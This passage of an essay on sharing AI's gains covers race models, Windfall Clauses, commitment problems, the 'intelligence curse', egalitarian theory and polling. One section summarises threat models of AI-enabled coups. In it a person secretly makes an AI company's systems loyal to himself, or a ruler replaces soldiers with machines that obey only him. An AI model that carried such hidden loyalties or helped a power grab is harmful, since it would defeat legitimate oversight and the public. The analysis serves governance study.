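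Albrecht objects that savers would fund fewer machines, but it would also be difficult to get every country to join. As more countries agree, any country that stays out can attract more investment, and a small country might get rich by refusing. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, which shows that some agreement is possible. But the United States later won exemptions for its own companies, which include most of the AI companies that such a tax would need to reach.

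A body strong enough to enforce a tax on AI fortunes everywhere would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Governments would also have to agree on who gets the money. If each country kept what it collected from its own residents, the United States would collect most of the tax and Malawi almost none.

### Which public gets paid?

The findings in Sanders's bill say that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity". But the bill spends the money on people in the United States, who make up about 4% of humanity. OpenAI's fund and Altman's offer are also for Americans.

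There is a case for limiting the fund to Americans. The American government has authority over these companies and answers to American voters, who may lose their jobs to AI. In Nagel's view, those voters also have claims on one another that foreigners lack. A fund that pays each voter $820 also has a much better chance politically than one that pays them $34.

A fund could also split its payout between Americans and the world's poorest people. If Sanders's fund paid out 4% a year and sent a tenth of that abroad, each American would give up $82 a year. That would provide $34 a year for each of the roughly 820 million people who live on less than $3 a day, the same amount they would get if the fund divided its whole payout equally among everyone on Earth.

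Without such an arrangement, Malawi could still tax the AI services its residents buy, but much of the cost would fall on Ana and her neighbours.

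## Does broad sharing reduce races, conflict and seizures of power?

Someone who thinks Americans owe nothing to people in Malawi or China might still want to share AI's gains with them, because sharing could make the transition safer. If losing the race to AGI were less harmful, developers and governments would have less reason to rush or to attack whoever was ahead. Sharing might also help the public keep some influence over its rulers after machines take over the work.

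### Why developers might rush

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the developer's *enmity* towards the rival. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. Developers with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while for those with an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

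Suppose a cautious developer has a 40% chance of finishing first, with a 10% risk of disaster whoever wins. If it hurries, its chance of finishing first rises to 60% and the risk of disaster to 20%. Its expected payoffs are:

Caution: 0.9 × [0.4 + 0.6(1 − e)] = 0.9 − 0.54e

Haste: 0.8 × [0.6 + 0.4(1 − e)] = 0.8 − 0.32e

The developer does better by hurrying when enmity, e, is above about 0.45. It expects 0.54 from haste and 0.47 from caution when e is 0.8, but 0.70 from haste and 0.74 from caution when e is 0.3.

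Sharing can lead a developer to prefer caution. Suppose enmity is 0.8, and both developers promise that whoever wins will give the other part of the prize. If the rival's behaviour stays the same, a developer will prefer caution once the promised part is worth more than about 22% of the prize, provided it believes the promise. If both developers expect any winner to keep the promise only one time in five, even a promise of the whole prize isn't enough.

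In the full model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. With the maximum capability set at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
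|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but extra teams increase it in both columns. If two teams who knew nothing about each other's capabilities shared enough to halve their enmity, but what they shared let three more teams join the race, the risk would rise from 50% to 60%.

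Sharing technology can also shrink the winner's lead, which lowers its safety level. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 therefore has a safety level of 50%. If it shares technology that cuts its lead to 0.2 and enmity stays the same, its safety level falls to 25%. Enmity would have to fall to 0.4 to keep the safety level at 50%.

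Armstrong and colleagues list shared technology among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. But Dennis and colleagues cite later work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that suggests sharing could draw more states into a race. A state that is far behind might not bother to race, but might join in if someone gave it the technology to catch up.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that all teams have the same enmity, only one can win, and a disaster ruins them all equally. Teams can't spy on one another, sabotage one another or lobby for regulation. They know exactly how safe their own systems are, which real developers don't. Precautions always slow them down, whereas in reality some safety research also makes AI more useful. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

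Hostility may also have little to do with money. If a government fears that a rival will use AI to overthrow it, the rival's promise of a tenth of the profits won't make it feel much safer.

### When firms would sign a Windfall Clause

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add a Windfall Clause to the race model, so that the winner has to donate part of its prize to good causes. Firms may not value those causes as highly as their own profits. The model measures this with a number w, which is 0 if a firm likes the donations as much as keeping the money, and 1 if it thinks they are as bad as a disaster. If the winner donates a share τ, the firms behave as if their enmity were:

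e(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner has to donate half its prize, and w is 0.2. Effective enmity falls to 0.44, just low enough for the developer in the first example to choose caution. Its expected payoff is 0.59 with the clause, compared with 0.54 if it rushes without the clause. The developer does better even though it would have to give away half its prize if it won, because the race is safer and losing is less bad.

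Bova and colleagues find that firms would often agree to donate everything. In their main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster without a clause is about 23%. A full donation reduces this risk to zero by removing the reason to race. Both firms are better off signing if w is at most about 0.4. With five firms, the limit rises to about 0.67. Those firms would sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory, because racing without the clause is so dangerous.

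The clause would bind nobody until every competitor had joined, so that firms would not wait for others to sign first. A single firm could therefore block it. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause has no selfish reason to join, because the clause would cost it money without making it safer.

Firms might also want to leave once they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues compare a clause that firms sign before they know this with one they sign afterwards. Suppose everyone knows that the leading firm would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster without a clause. If w is 0.2, a clause that makes the winner donate 56% of its prize eliminates the risk and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.89. The leader might want to renegotiate a stricter clause that it had signed earlier, but it would usually prefer that clause to none. Bova and colleagues therefore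 call the early promise credible.

This covers only what firms want during the race. After a safe win, the winner has already benefited from everyone's caution and would do better by keeping the money. Bova and colleagues mention O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts, and reply that firms have a strong incentive to find ways to bind themselves. That incentive doesn't show that such ways exist.

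The model also assumes that a firm values the donations equally whether it wins or loses. If the winning chief executive directs the money to his favourite causes, as Larks fears, he gives up very little and his rivals gain very little, so the firms would race about as hard as before.

### Paying other countries to cooperate

Governments could use AI's benefits to encourage countries to join safety agreements. All countries might be safer if they followed common standards, but each may be tempted to ignore them to help its own AI industry. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving countries access to AI on condition that they join an agreement and comply with it.

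*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes how the United States might do this. It could give allies monitored access to its best unreleased models if they took steps at home to stop the spread of AI weapons. It could also offer a competitor useful defensive systems in exchange for stopping its most dangerous AI development and not stealing American models. If the deal secured the American lead, American developers could spend more time on safety.

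But a competitor might refuse to give up its AI programme for money or medicine. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing from *power-sharing*, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. If China stopped developing advanced AI in return for ordinary benefits, the United States could later stop providing them, leaving China with neither the benefits nor advanced AI of its own. If China expected this, it might prefer to attack American data centres while it still could.

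The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of *commitment problem* in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states can prefer a deal to a war and still fight, because one will be stronger later and can't credibly promise not to exploit that strength.

Suppose AI will create gains worth 100, and two states are equally strong today. If they fought now, each would have a 50% chance of getting the 100 and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40 from war. The leading state offers its rival 45 next year if the rival stops developing AI. Both states would do better under this deal than by fighting.

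By next year, though, AI will have raised the leader's chance of winning a war to 90%. The rival would then have a 10% chance of getting the 100 and would lose 10 in the fighting whether or not it won, so on average it would gain nothing from a war. The leader could therefore keep everything without giving the rival a reason to fight. If the rival expects this, it will fight now.

The leader could solve the problem by paying more than 40 in advance, but the gains from AI don't exist yet. It could instead place other assets with a neutral party, which would hand them over if the leader broke the deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests this, along with inspections, treaties and small reversible steps. China could, for example, pause its programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States cheated. But the threat to restart weakens as the leader pulls further ahead.

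According to the post, all of these methods may fail near the end of the race, when AI might give the leader new weapons, great wealth and even protection from nuclear attack. Other states might then reject any deal that depended on the leader's goodwill. A joint project in which the rival had a real veto might work better because it would stop one side from gaining so much power over the other, but the leader would have to give up the dominance it was racing for.

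Some kinds of sharing make the giver safer without relying on a promise. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in space with other governments, including China's, because a satellite collision would harm everyone. A government might give away AI systems that detect new diseases or block cyberattacks for the same reason, even to a country it didn't trust.

### Atoms for Peace

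Atoms for Peace is a precedent for sharing a dangerous technology in return for restraint. Under the programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and research. Dennis and colleagues report a proposal for a similar AI programme, in which countries that developed AI safely and kept high-risk models from spreading would receive its benefits.

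The record of nuclear sharing is discouraging. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them, even when the help was seemingly harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he summarised a study of the nuclear trade from 1945 to 2000, which found the effect especially strong when a country faced an international crisis after receiving help. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

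Fuhrmann also studied why countries gave this help in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, using more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found strong evidence that they had strategic motives and very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices. Some of the countries they helped may have had dangerous neighbours and wanted a bomb anyway, so the help may not have caused all of the increase.

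*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* takes a more favourable view of civilian programmes. Its title is compatible with Fuhrmann's finding because help can be dangerous even if few recipients seek a bomb. For example, help might triple a country's chance of seeking one from 2% to 6%, and 94 out of 100 recipients would still never try. Imported reactors can also give inspectors a reason to visit, and suppliers can threaten to stop delivering fuel.

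The comparison with AI depends on what people share. A country that buys electricity from a neighbour's nuclear plant gets power but no plutonium. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI system online gets medical advice but not the system itself. Chips and trained engineers are more like reactors and nuclear scientists, because the country that receives them can use them for other purposes after a quarrel with the supplier.

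AI may also be harder to control than nuclear technology. A country needs uranium or plutonium to build each new bomb, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. But a country with reliable access to a good AI would gain less by secretly building its own, whereas cheap nuclear electricity doesn't protect a country from its neighbour's bombs.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

Within a country, concentration of AI wealth could weaken the public's influence over its government. The essay series The Intelligence Curse argues that powerful people look after ordinary people because ordinary people make them money through work and taxes, and because ordinary people can threaten their power by voting or revolting. After AGI, the first reason would disappear. A government could get its revenue from AI companies, and would no longer profit from educating people whose labour nobody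 needed.

This applies even to jobs that people prefer humans to do. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but without an income they can't pay one, and the government has no financial reason to. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might also fall behind countries that didn't.

The essays compare this to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Rulers who can raise money by selling these resources do not need to make their people richer in order to tax them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but in 2024 nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

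Resource wealth doesn't always have this effect, though. The Intelligence Curse quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades came to power. Both later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109.

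Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler feared losing power. They find that autocrats in resource-rich states share more when people can credibly threaten to revolt. The Intelligence Curse accepts this but gives reasons to doubt that the threat of revolt would help after AGI. Rulers could return to repression once the danger passed, AI surveillance could find rebels before they organised, and armed drones could defeat those who did.

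The essays cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption for decades before it found oil. If AI wealth has similar effects, countries will need good institutions before the money arrives.

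A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, but they are only two countries. Masi and Ricciuti's study is better evidence because it compares many countries before and after they discovered oil.

Oil states are also an imperfect guide to a much richer economy. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, a minimum income of $100,000 a year for everyone would take only 7% of world output, so a ruler with a little goodwill could afford to be generous. A ruler with no goodwill would have less reason to act generously than the rulers of oil states have today, because those rulers still need some people to drill the wells and provide security.

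The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If AI companies provided as large a share elsewhere as oil does in these two countries, governments would depend much less on ordinary taxpayers. Voters could still remove these governments as long as elections continued.

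### Taking power with machines

In a *power grab*, a person or small group uses AI to take control of a state or of society without legitimate authority. Coups normally need many helpers, including soldiers who leave their barracks and officials who follow orders, and they fail if enough of these people refuse.

In its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought warned that AI could remove this obstacle. A president could replace soldiers with machines that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself before the government used them. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup that nobody else expected.

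Paying everyone an income may not reduce the risk of a coup. Suppose a country's AI economy produces 100 a year, and the law gives 60 to the public and leaves the government with 40. A president who ignored the law could take all 100. If the law had already given him everything, he would gain no money by breaking it. So a generous law can make a coup more tempting for the person already in charge, unless it also makes a coup harder to carry out.

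Broad sharing might make seizures of power less likely by giving people something to defend. Citizens who receive a share of the wealth have a strong reason to resist a president who would take it, while people with nothing might support a usurper who promised them a share. Spreading wealth also leaves fewer people rich enough to buy a private army. But if machines do the fighting and obey one person, a population that is ready to resist may still lose.

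### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel discuss a well-known theory that democracy spread because factories gave many workers economic power and made it easy for them to organise. On this view, people would lose their political power once nobody needed their work. Some who accept the theory want to steer technology so that the economy always needs workers, but Trammell and Patel think this is hopeless.

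Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because production depends on them or because they can cause destruction. Everyone might lose the first kind of power and still have the second. If AI let ordinary people design biological weapons, a worker who had lost his job could threaten to release a virus unless someone paid him $100,000 a year. Trammell and Patel don't recommend this. They want governments to find a safer way to give people enough power to demand a say in how the country is run.

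They compare this to exercise. People used to stay fit because their jobs involved physical labour. When jobs became less physical, it made more sense to go to the gym than to return to the fields. Similarly, if work no longer keeps power spread out, a society could do so deliberately.

Destructive power is hard to use in moderation. If everyone in the world could make a deadly virus and one person in a million chose to release it, there would be about 8,200 attacks. The danger would also give governments a good excuse for the surveillance that The Intelligence Curse predicts will make revolt impossible. And a threat to kill at random doesn't help citizens bargain, because they can't direct it at the officials who mistreat them or agree to call it off.

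Workers on strike can stop one factory, state their demands and return the next day. The shutdown switches that Trammell and Ho describe, which would let citizens turn off some of the machines they owned, are more like a strike than a virus is. The switches would have to keep working even if the government wanted to disable them, and an enemy might learn to trigger them all at once.

### Cash, ownership or control

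The different things that people might share have quite different effects on safety.

| What people share | Effect on a race | Effect on a ruler's power | Danger it may spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Makes losing less costly | Little, if the ruler can stop the payments | Little |
| Shares with votes | Makes losing less costly, if the winner respects foreign owners | Gives owners some say over companies | Little |
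| Monitored online access | Makes losing less costly and barely reduces the leader's head start | Helps citizens and critics until someone cuts them off | Some misuse |
| Downloadable models and chips | May bring new competitors into the race | Gives people tools that are hard to take back | Much more misuse |
| A veto over the leading AI systems | Makes a rival's victory less frightening | Stops one person from using them alone | Little, but it may delay urgent decisions |

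Cash is the easiest benefit to share safely, but it works best against the least dangerous motives. It can reassure a company that fears missing out on profits. It does much less to reassure a government that fears conquest, or citizens whose ruler decides each month whether to pay them.

Trammell and Patel therefore think governments should redistribute capital as well as income. If income were all that mattered, they say, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally, which would be more efficient. The main reason to keep private property after full automation is to stop the state, or anyone else, from controlling all the machines.

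Ownership protects people only if it comes with some control. If a million people own shares in a robot factory but its robots obey the chief executive, he can ignore the shareholders. Wider access to AI gives people more direct power, since journalists could use it to investigate the government and opposition parties could use it to detect a plot to seize power. But a model capable enough to do this might also help a terrorist, especially if anyone can download it.

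Shared control over a single system avoids some of this conflict because it doesn't create more copies. Suppose one official controls a country's most powerful AI, and there is a 10% chance he would use it to seize power. If using it required the agreement of four out of seven officials, each with the same 10% chance of joining a plot, the risk would fall to about 0.3%, assuming they decide independently. If a president appoints all seven for their loyalty to him, the risk could be close to 10% again.

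## Is fairness valued for itself or for the stability it brings?

If sharing AI's gains matters only because it makes races, wars and coups less likely, nobody has a reason to share once those dangers have passed. People who think there would still be a reason to share disagree about what it is.

Parfit calls egalitarians *telic* if they think inequality is bad in itself, and *deontic* if they think only that it can be wrong to cause or maintain it, perhaps because people have a right to equal shares. Others value equality only for its effects, since inequality can lead to conflict or envy, or put some people in the power of others.

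Parfit separates these views with an imaginary Divided World, in which the two halves of humanity live on either side of an ocean that nobody has crossed. People on one side have a well-being of 100 and people on the other have 200. Parfit asks whether it would be better if everyone had 140, even though the average would fall from 150. The inequality can't cause envy or conflict, because neither side knows that the other exists, and nobody did anything wrong to create it. Only telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, can object to it, though a prioritarian might also prefer 140 for everyone out of concern for the people at 100.

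After an AI transition, rich and poor people would know about each other, and the rich would rely on laws and machines to protect what they owned. These views also differ on two cases closer to that situation.

### An elite that nobody can overthrow

Imagine that a few thousand people own nearly everything and command a police force of machines. Everyone else lives comfortably, and revolt is impossible.

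Telic egalitarians object to this society even if nobody in it minds, though most would still prefer it to equal poverty.

Deontic egalitarians care about how the division came about and who maintains it. Even if the market scattered wealth as blindly as the gust of wind in Parfit's example, the owners of that wealth use police machines every day to keep others away from it, and they have to justify doing so.

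On some deontic views, only people who helped produce the goods have a right to equal shares. Parfit points out that children, future generations, and people whose disabilities stop them from contributing get nothing on such views. Under full automation, nearly everyone would be in that position, and they would lose their right to a share at the same time as the power to strike.

People who want equality only because it prevents revolt have no objection to this society. Suppose the owners could once keep the peace by paying the public 300 a year or by spending 400 on human police, so they paid the public. If machines can now keep the peace for 50, the owners save 250 a year by stopping the payments, and revolt is no more likely than before. The public then stays comfortable only if the owners are generous or slow to stop the payments.

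But inequality has other effects that force can't prevent. Parfit discusses Nagel's claims that inequality weakens the self-respect of people who are worse off and damages fraternal feeling in a society. These are also claims about effects, so someone can accept them without being a telic egalitarian. Parfit adds that servility might be bad for people even if they don't mind it. Someone who values equality for its effects can therefore object to the secure elite, as long as they care about more than order.

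### Equal shares that lead to war

Equality can also make peace harder to keep. In the earlier example, two states have to divide AI gains worth 100 and would each lose 10 in a war. Suppose now that they have equal populations and one has an 80% chance of winning. The stronger state expects 70 from war, and its rival expects 10. If they agree on equal shares, the stronger state gets only 50, so it expects to do better by attacking. An agreement will last only if it gives the stronger state between 70 and 90.

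Someone who cares only about peace might give the stronger state 80 and its rival 20. Each would then have 10 more than it expects from war, so neither would be close to breaking the agreement. A telic egalitarian who also wants peace would make the split as equal as possible without too much danger of war, perhaps 72 and 28, and would still think the remaining gap bad.

A deontic egalitarian might say that the rival's people have a right to 50, so the stronger state wrongs them by using the threat of war to get more. It may still be sensible for the rival to accept less than 50 rather than risk an invasion, just as it may be sensible to hand a robber your wallet even though he has no right to it.

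### Truces and fair terms

Rawls used the term *modus vivendi* for an agreement like the 80–20 split, which suits both sides only while their relative power stays the same. His example in *Political Liberalism* (1993) is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the 16th century. Each side believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become strong enough. Rawls contrasted this with *stability for the right reasons*, in which people keep to the terms because they accept them as fair, and still do when the balance of power changes.

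This difference would matter a lot if AI quickly made the stronger state even stronger, since that state might then expect more from war than its share of 80. A state that kept the agreement because it thought the terms were fair would still have a reason to keep it.

Anyone who wants an agreement to survive a shift in power has a practical reason to want the parties to care about fairness for its own sake. Pretending to care won't work for long if the other side can tell.

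This brings the two kinds of value closer together, but they remain distinct. The owners with the police machines don't expect to lose their advantage, so they don't need anyone to accept their terms as fair. People can also sincerely accept unfair terms, as many at the bottom of caste societies may have done. And Rawls worked out what justice required before he asked whether a just society would be stable, and didn't think an arrangement became just by lasting.

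### Will people pay to resist an unfair division?

Rawls's kind of stability depends on people who care enough about fair terms to give something up for them. Economists have looked for such people using the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, receives some money and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

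Most people don't behave like that. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) reports that proposers in industrialised societies offer 40% to 50% on average, and that people tend to see offers below 20% to 30% as unfair and refuse them. In the *dictator game*, where the other player can't refuse, the average offer is about 28%, and 36% of proposers give nothing. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

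These experiments usually involve small sums. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the stakes a thousandfold in villages in north-east India. Proposers rarely make very low offers, so the experimenters explained to them why a low offer could make sense. Almost nine in ten then offered less than 30%. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, give the refusal rates for one version of the experiment:

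| Money to divide | Roughly equal to | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours' pay | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours' pay | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours' pay | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours' pay | 0% |

The figure of zero refusals is slightly misleading. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), the whole experiment had one refusal in 24 games at the highest stake, and people still refused more than a quarter of offers when a month's income was at stake.

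The fall makes sense, since refusing 20% of the smallest stake cost a villager about 20 minutes' pay, while refusing 20% of the largest would have cost her 320 hours' pay. An experiment in Slovakia found a smaller fall. Refusals of offers below half dropped from 26% to 14% when the stakes rose from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages. But Karagözoğlu and Urhan find no consistent effect of stakes across all the bargaining experiments they review, though few of those involved sums as large as the ones in India.

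Willingness to refuse unfair offers also varies between societies. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found that most villagers they tested on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of nothing.

### What the game suggests about AI wealth

Andersen and colleagues ask how many people who would turn down 1% of $10 would also turn down 1% of $10 million. Their results suggest that many people would accept a very small share of AI's gains if it made them rich. In the opening case with hundredfold growth, few people would give up five times today's average income to punish the owners. With only tenfold growth, billions of people would be better off in the old economy. We can learn little about them from the experiment, because refusing would be in their interest.

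People also accept less when they don't know how much there is to share. In a study that Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, 45 people stated the smallest offer they would take. Their average minimum was 20% of stakes between $10 and $100, but only 10.5% of an imaginary $1 million. When they didn't know how much the person making the offer had, 29 of the 45 said they would accept one cent, compared with 11 when they did know. An owner who shared only to avoid trouble would therefore have a reason to hide how large the gains were.

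But people can accept an offer without approving of it. A villager who takes 2,000 rupees out of 20,000 may find the offer insulting and still need the money. She can also take away the proposer's share by refusing, a power that most people might lose after full automation. Economists call a variant without that power the impunity game, because refusing hurts only the person who refuses. A strike by workers whom nobody needs would likewise hurt only the strikers.

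People give less on average when nobody can make them share, as in the dictator game, but most still give something. Larney and colleagues find that the share offered in this game falls slightly when the stakes rise, and falls further when they rise by more. People also give away less of money they have earned, and many founders would see their fortunes as earned. So if owners behaved like the players in these experiments, they might keep sharing when they no longer had to, but they would probably share a smaller part of a larger fortune.

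### What Americans want and expect

Surveys from 2026 suggest that most Americans want a share of AI's gains. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, 65% say everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, a view held by 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Most groups' first choice is a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest adults lean towards public ownership, shares and retraining. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* reports that 69% of 1,690 adults surveyed in June supported moving half of these companies' shares into a public fund, as Sanders proposes.

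That support may not be very strong. Verasight, the polling firm that ran the June survey, showed 1,000 adults seven AI policies in July and let them choose any they would ask for. According to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 40% chose a dividend for all Americans funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres, more than chose any other policy. Only 9% wanted the government to do nothing. But 40% is well below the 69% in the June survey. The questions differed, so the gap doesn't measure a change of mind, but many people may agree to sharing when a pollster suggests it and still not see it as a priority.

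Many Americans expect AI to do more economic harm than good. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of adults think it will be bad for jobs over the next ten years, while 12% think it will be good. For the economy as a whole, 38% think it will be bad and 19% think it will be good. Gizmodo describes another poll in which nearly 60% chose helping American workers displaced by AI over giving tech companies incentives to keep the country ahead.

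None of these answers shows why people want a share. They might believe they have a right to it, dislike inequality, fear unrest or want the money. A pollster could separate some of these reasons by asking whether AI companies should still share if nobody could ever force them to. The surveys are also all American.

### Who had a say?

Many Americans want control over AI as well as money from it. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* reports that 81% of people in a survey on the share transfer think the government should be able to block AI systems it considers too risky, and 89% want companies to disclose their safety tests.

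A fair process can matter apart from who ends up with what. Malawi might get a free AI health service because officials in Washington and an American company agreed on the terms between themselves. Or it might get the same service on terms its own government helped write and could have rejected. A telic egalitarian sees no difference between the two arrangements if everyone ends up equally well off in both. Someone who cares only about stability prefers the second if Malawi is more likely to keep an agreement it helped write. Someone who values fair process prefers the second even if it is no more stable, because the first treats people in Malawi as if their views didn't count.

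Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have a right to a say in how advanced technology is governed, as well as a claim to benefit from it. A company could therefore share its gains in the way they propose and still treat people unfairly by denying them a say.

Parfit notes that fairness sometimes concerns only the procedure. If several people have an equal claim to something indivisible, a lottery can be fair even though one person gets everything. By the same reasoning, a fair vote could divide AI wealth unequally, and someone who values only fair process would have to accept the result. But it isn't always easy to judge whether a vote was fair. Californians, for example, rejected a tax on billionaires after its opponents had raised ten times as much money as its supporters.

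Consent doesn't prove that a distribution is fair either. The villagers in India consented to low offers, but refusing would have cost them months of pay. Consent is better evidence of fairness if people know how large the gains are, can refuse without ruin, and can change the terms by objecting.

Requiring everyone's consent would give everyone a veto, including a founder with $50 trillion. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed asking instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles behind an arrangement. This test covers children and future generations, whom nobody can consult. The founder could object to losing most of his fortune, but someone with no income and no way to earn one would have a stronger objection to his keeping all of it. However, somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable, and the founder may have more influence over that judge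 than the person with no income does.

### How much to share, with whom and for how long

These reasons for sharing lead to different policies.

| Reason for sharing | How much to share | With whom | Once the danger has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is bad in itself | More, until the cost in other values is too high | Everyone | Continue |
| People have a right to a fair share | Whatever they have a right to | Contributors, fellow citizens or everyone, depending on the right | Continue while the right lasts |
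| Sharing keeps the peace | As little as will prevent conflict | Anyone who could cause trouble | Stop |
| People should have a say | Whatever a fair procedure decides | Everyone affected takes part in the decision | Let the same people decide |

The stability argument favours dangerous countries over poor ones. In the example of the two states, a rival with a 20% chance of winning a war must receive at least 10 to keep the peace. If its chance were 10%, it would expect to gain nothing from fighting, and the stronger state could safely give it nothing. By this reasoning, a poor country with nuclear weapons has a much better claim than Malawi, and Malawi has a reason to become more dangerous.

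Telic egalitarians have the opposite problem, because their concern is so wide. Parfit thinks the natural version of their view covers everyone who ever lives, which makes it bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. If AI made everyone alive a hundred times richer and perfectly equal, it would still greatly increase inequality between the living and the dead. Telic egalitarians can welcome the change overall, but they have to count the added inequality as bad, even though nobody can share anything with the dead.

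Deontic egalitarians can avoid that result by limiting their concern to inequalities that people cause or maintain. They can also say, as Parfit suggests, that worse-off people have a claim to be brought up to the level of others, but not to have others brought down. This avoids the levelling-down objection, but they must still explain where the claim comes from and who has it.

Defenders of the stability argument can reply that an elite can never be sure the danger is over, because machines can fail and owners can turn on one another. If the owners have a 1% chance of losing control each year, they have about a 63% chance of losing it within a century. A cautious owner might therefore support a generous guaranteed minimum for everyone as insurance for his own family. This is a good reason to keep sharing, but it weakens if better machines reduce the risk, and the insurance works only if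 whoever takes over keeps paying the minimum.

Someone who wants sharing to outlast the danger should therefore care how agreements end. Temporary terms like Intelsat's can persuade countries to join, but if an agreement to share AI's gains expired after full automation, the owners might no longer need anyone's cooperation and so have little reason to renew it. Countries could still review the details every few years, but the payments should continue at the old rate unless the recipients agree to a new one.
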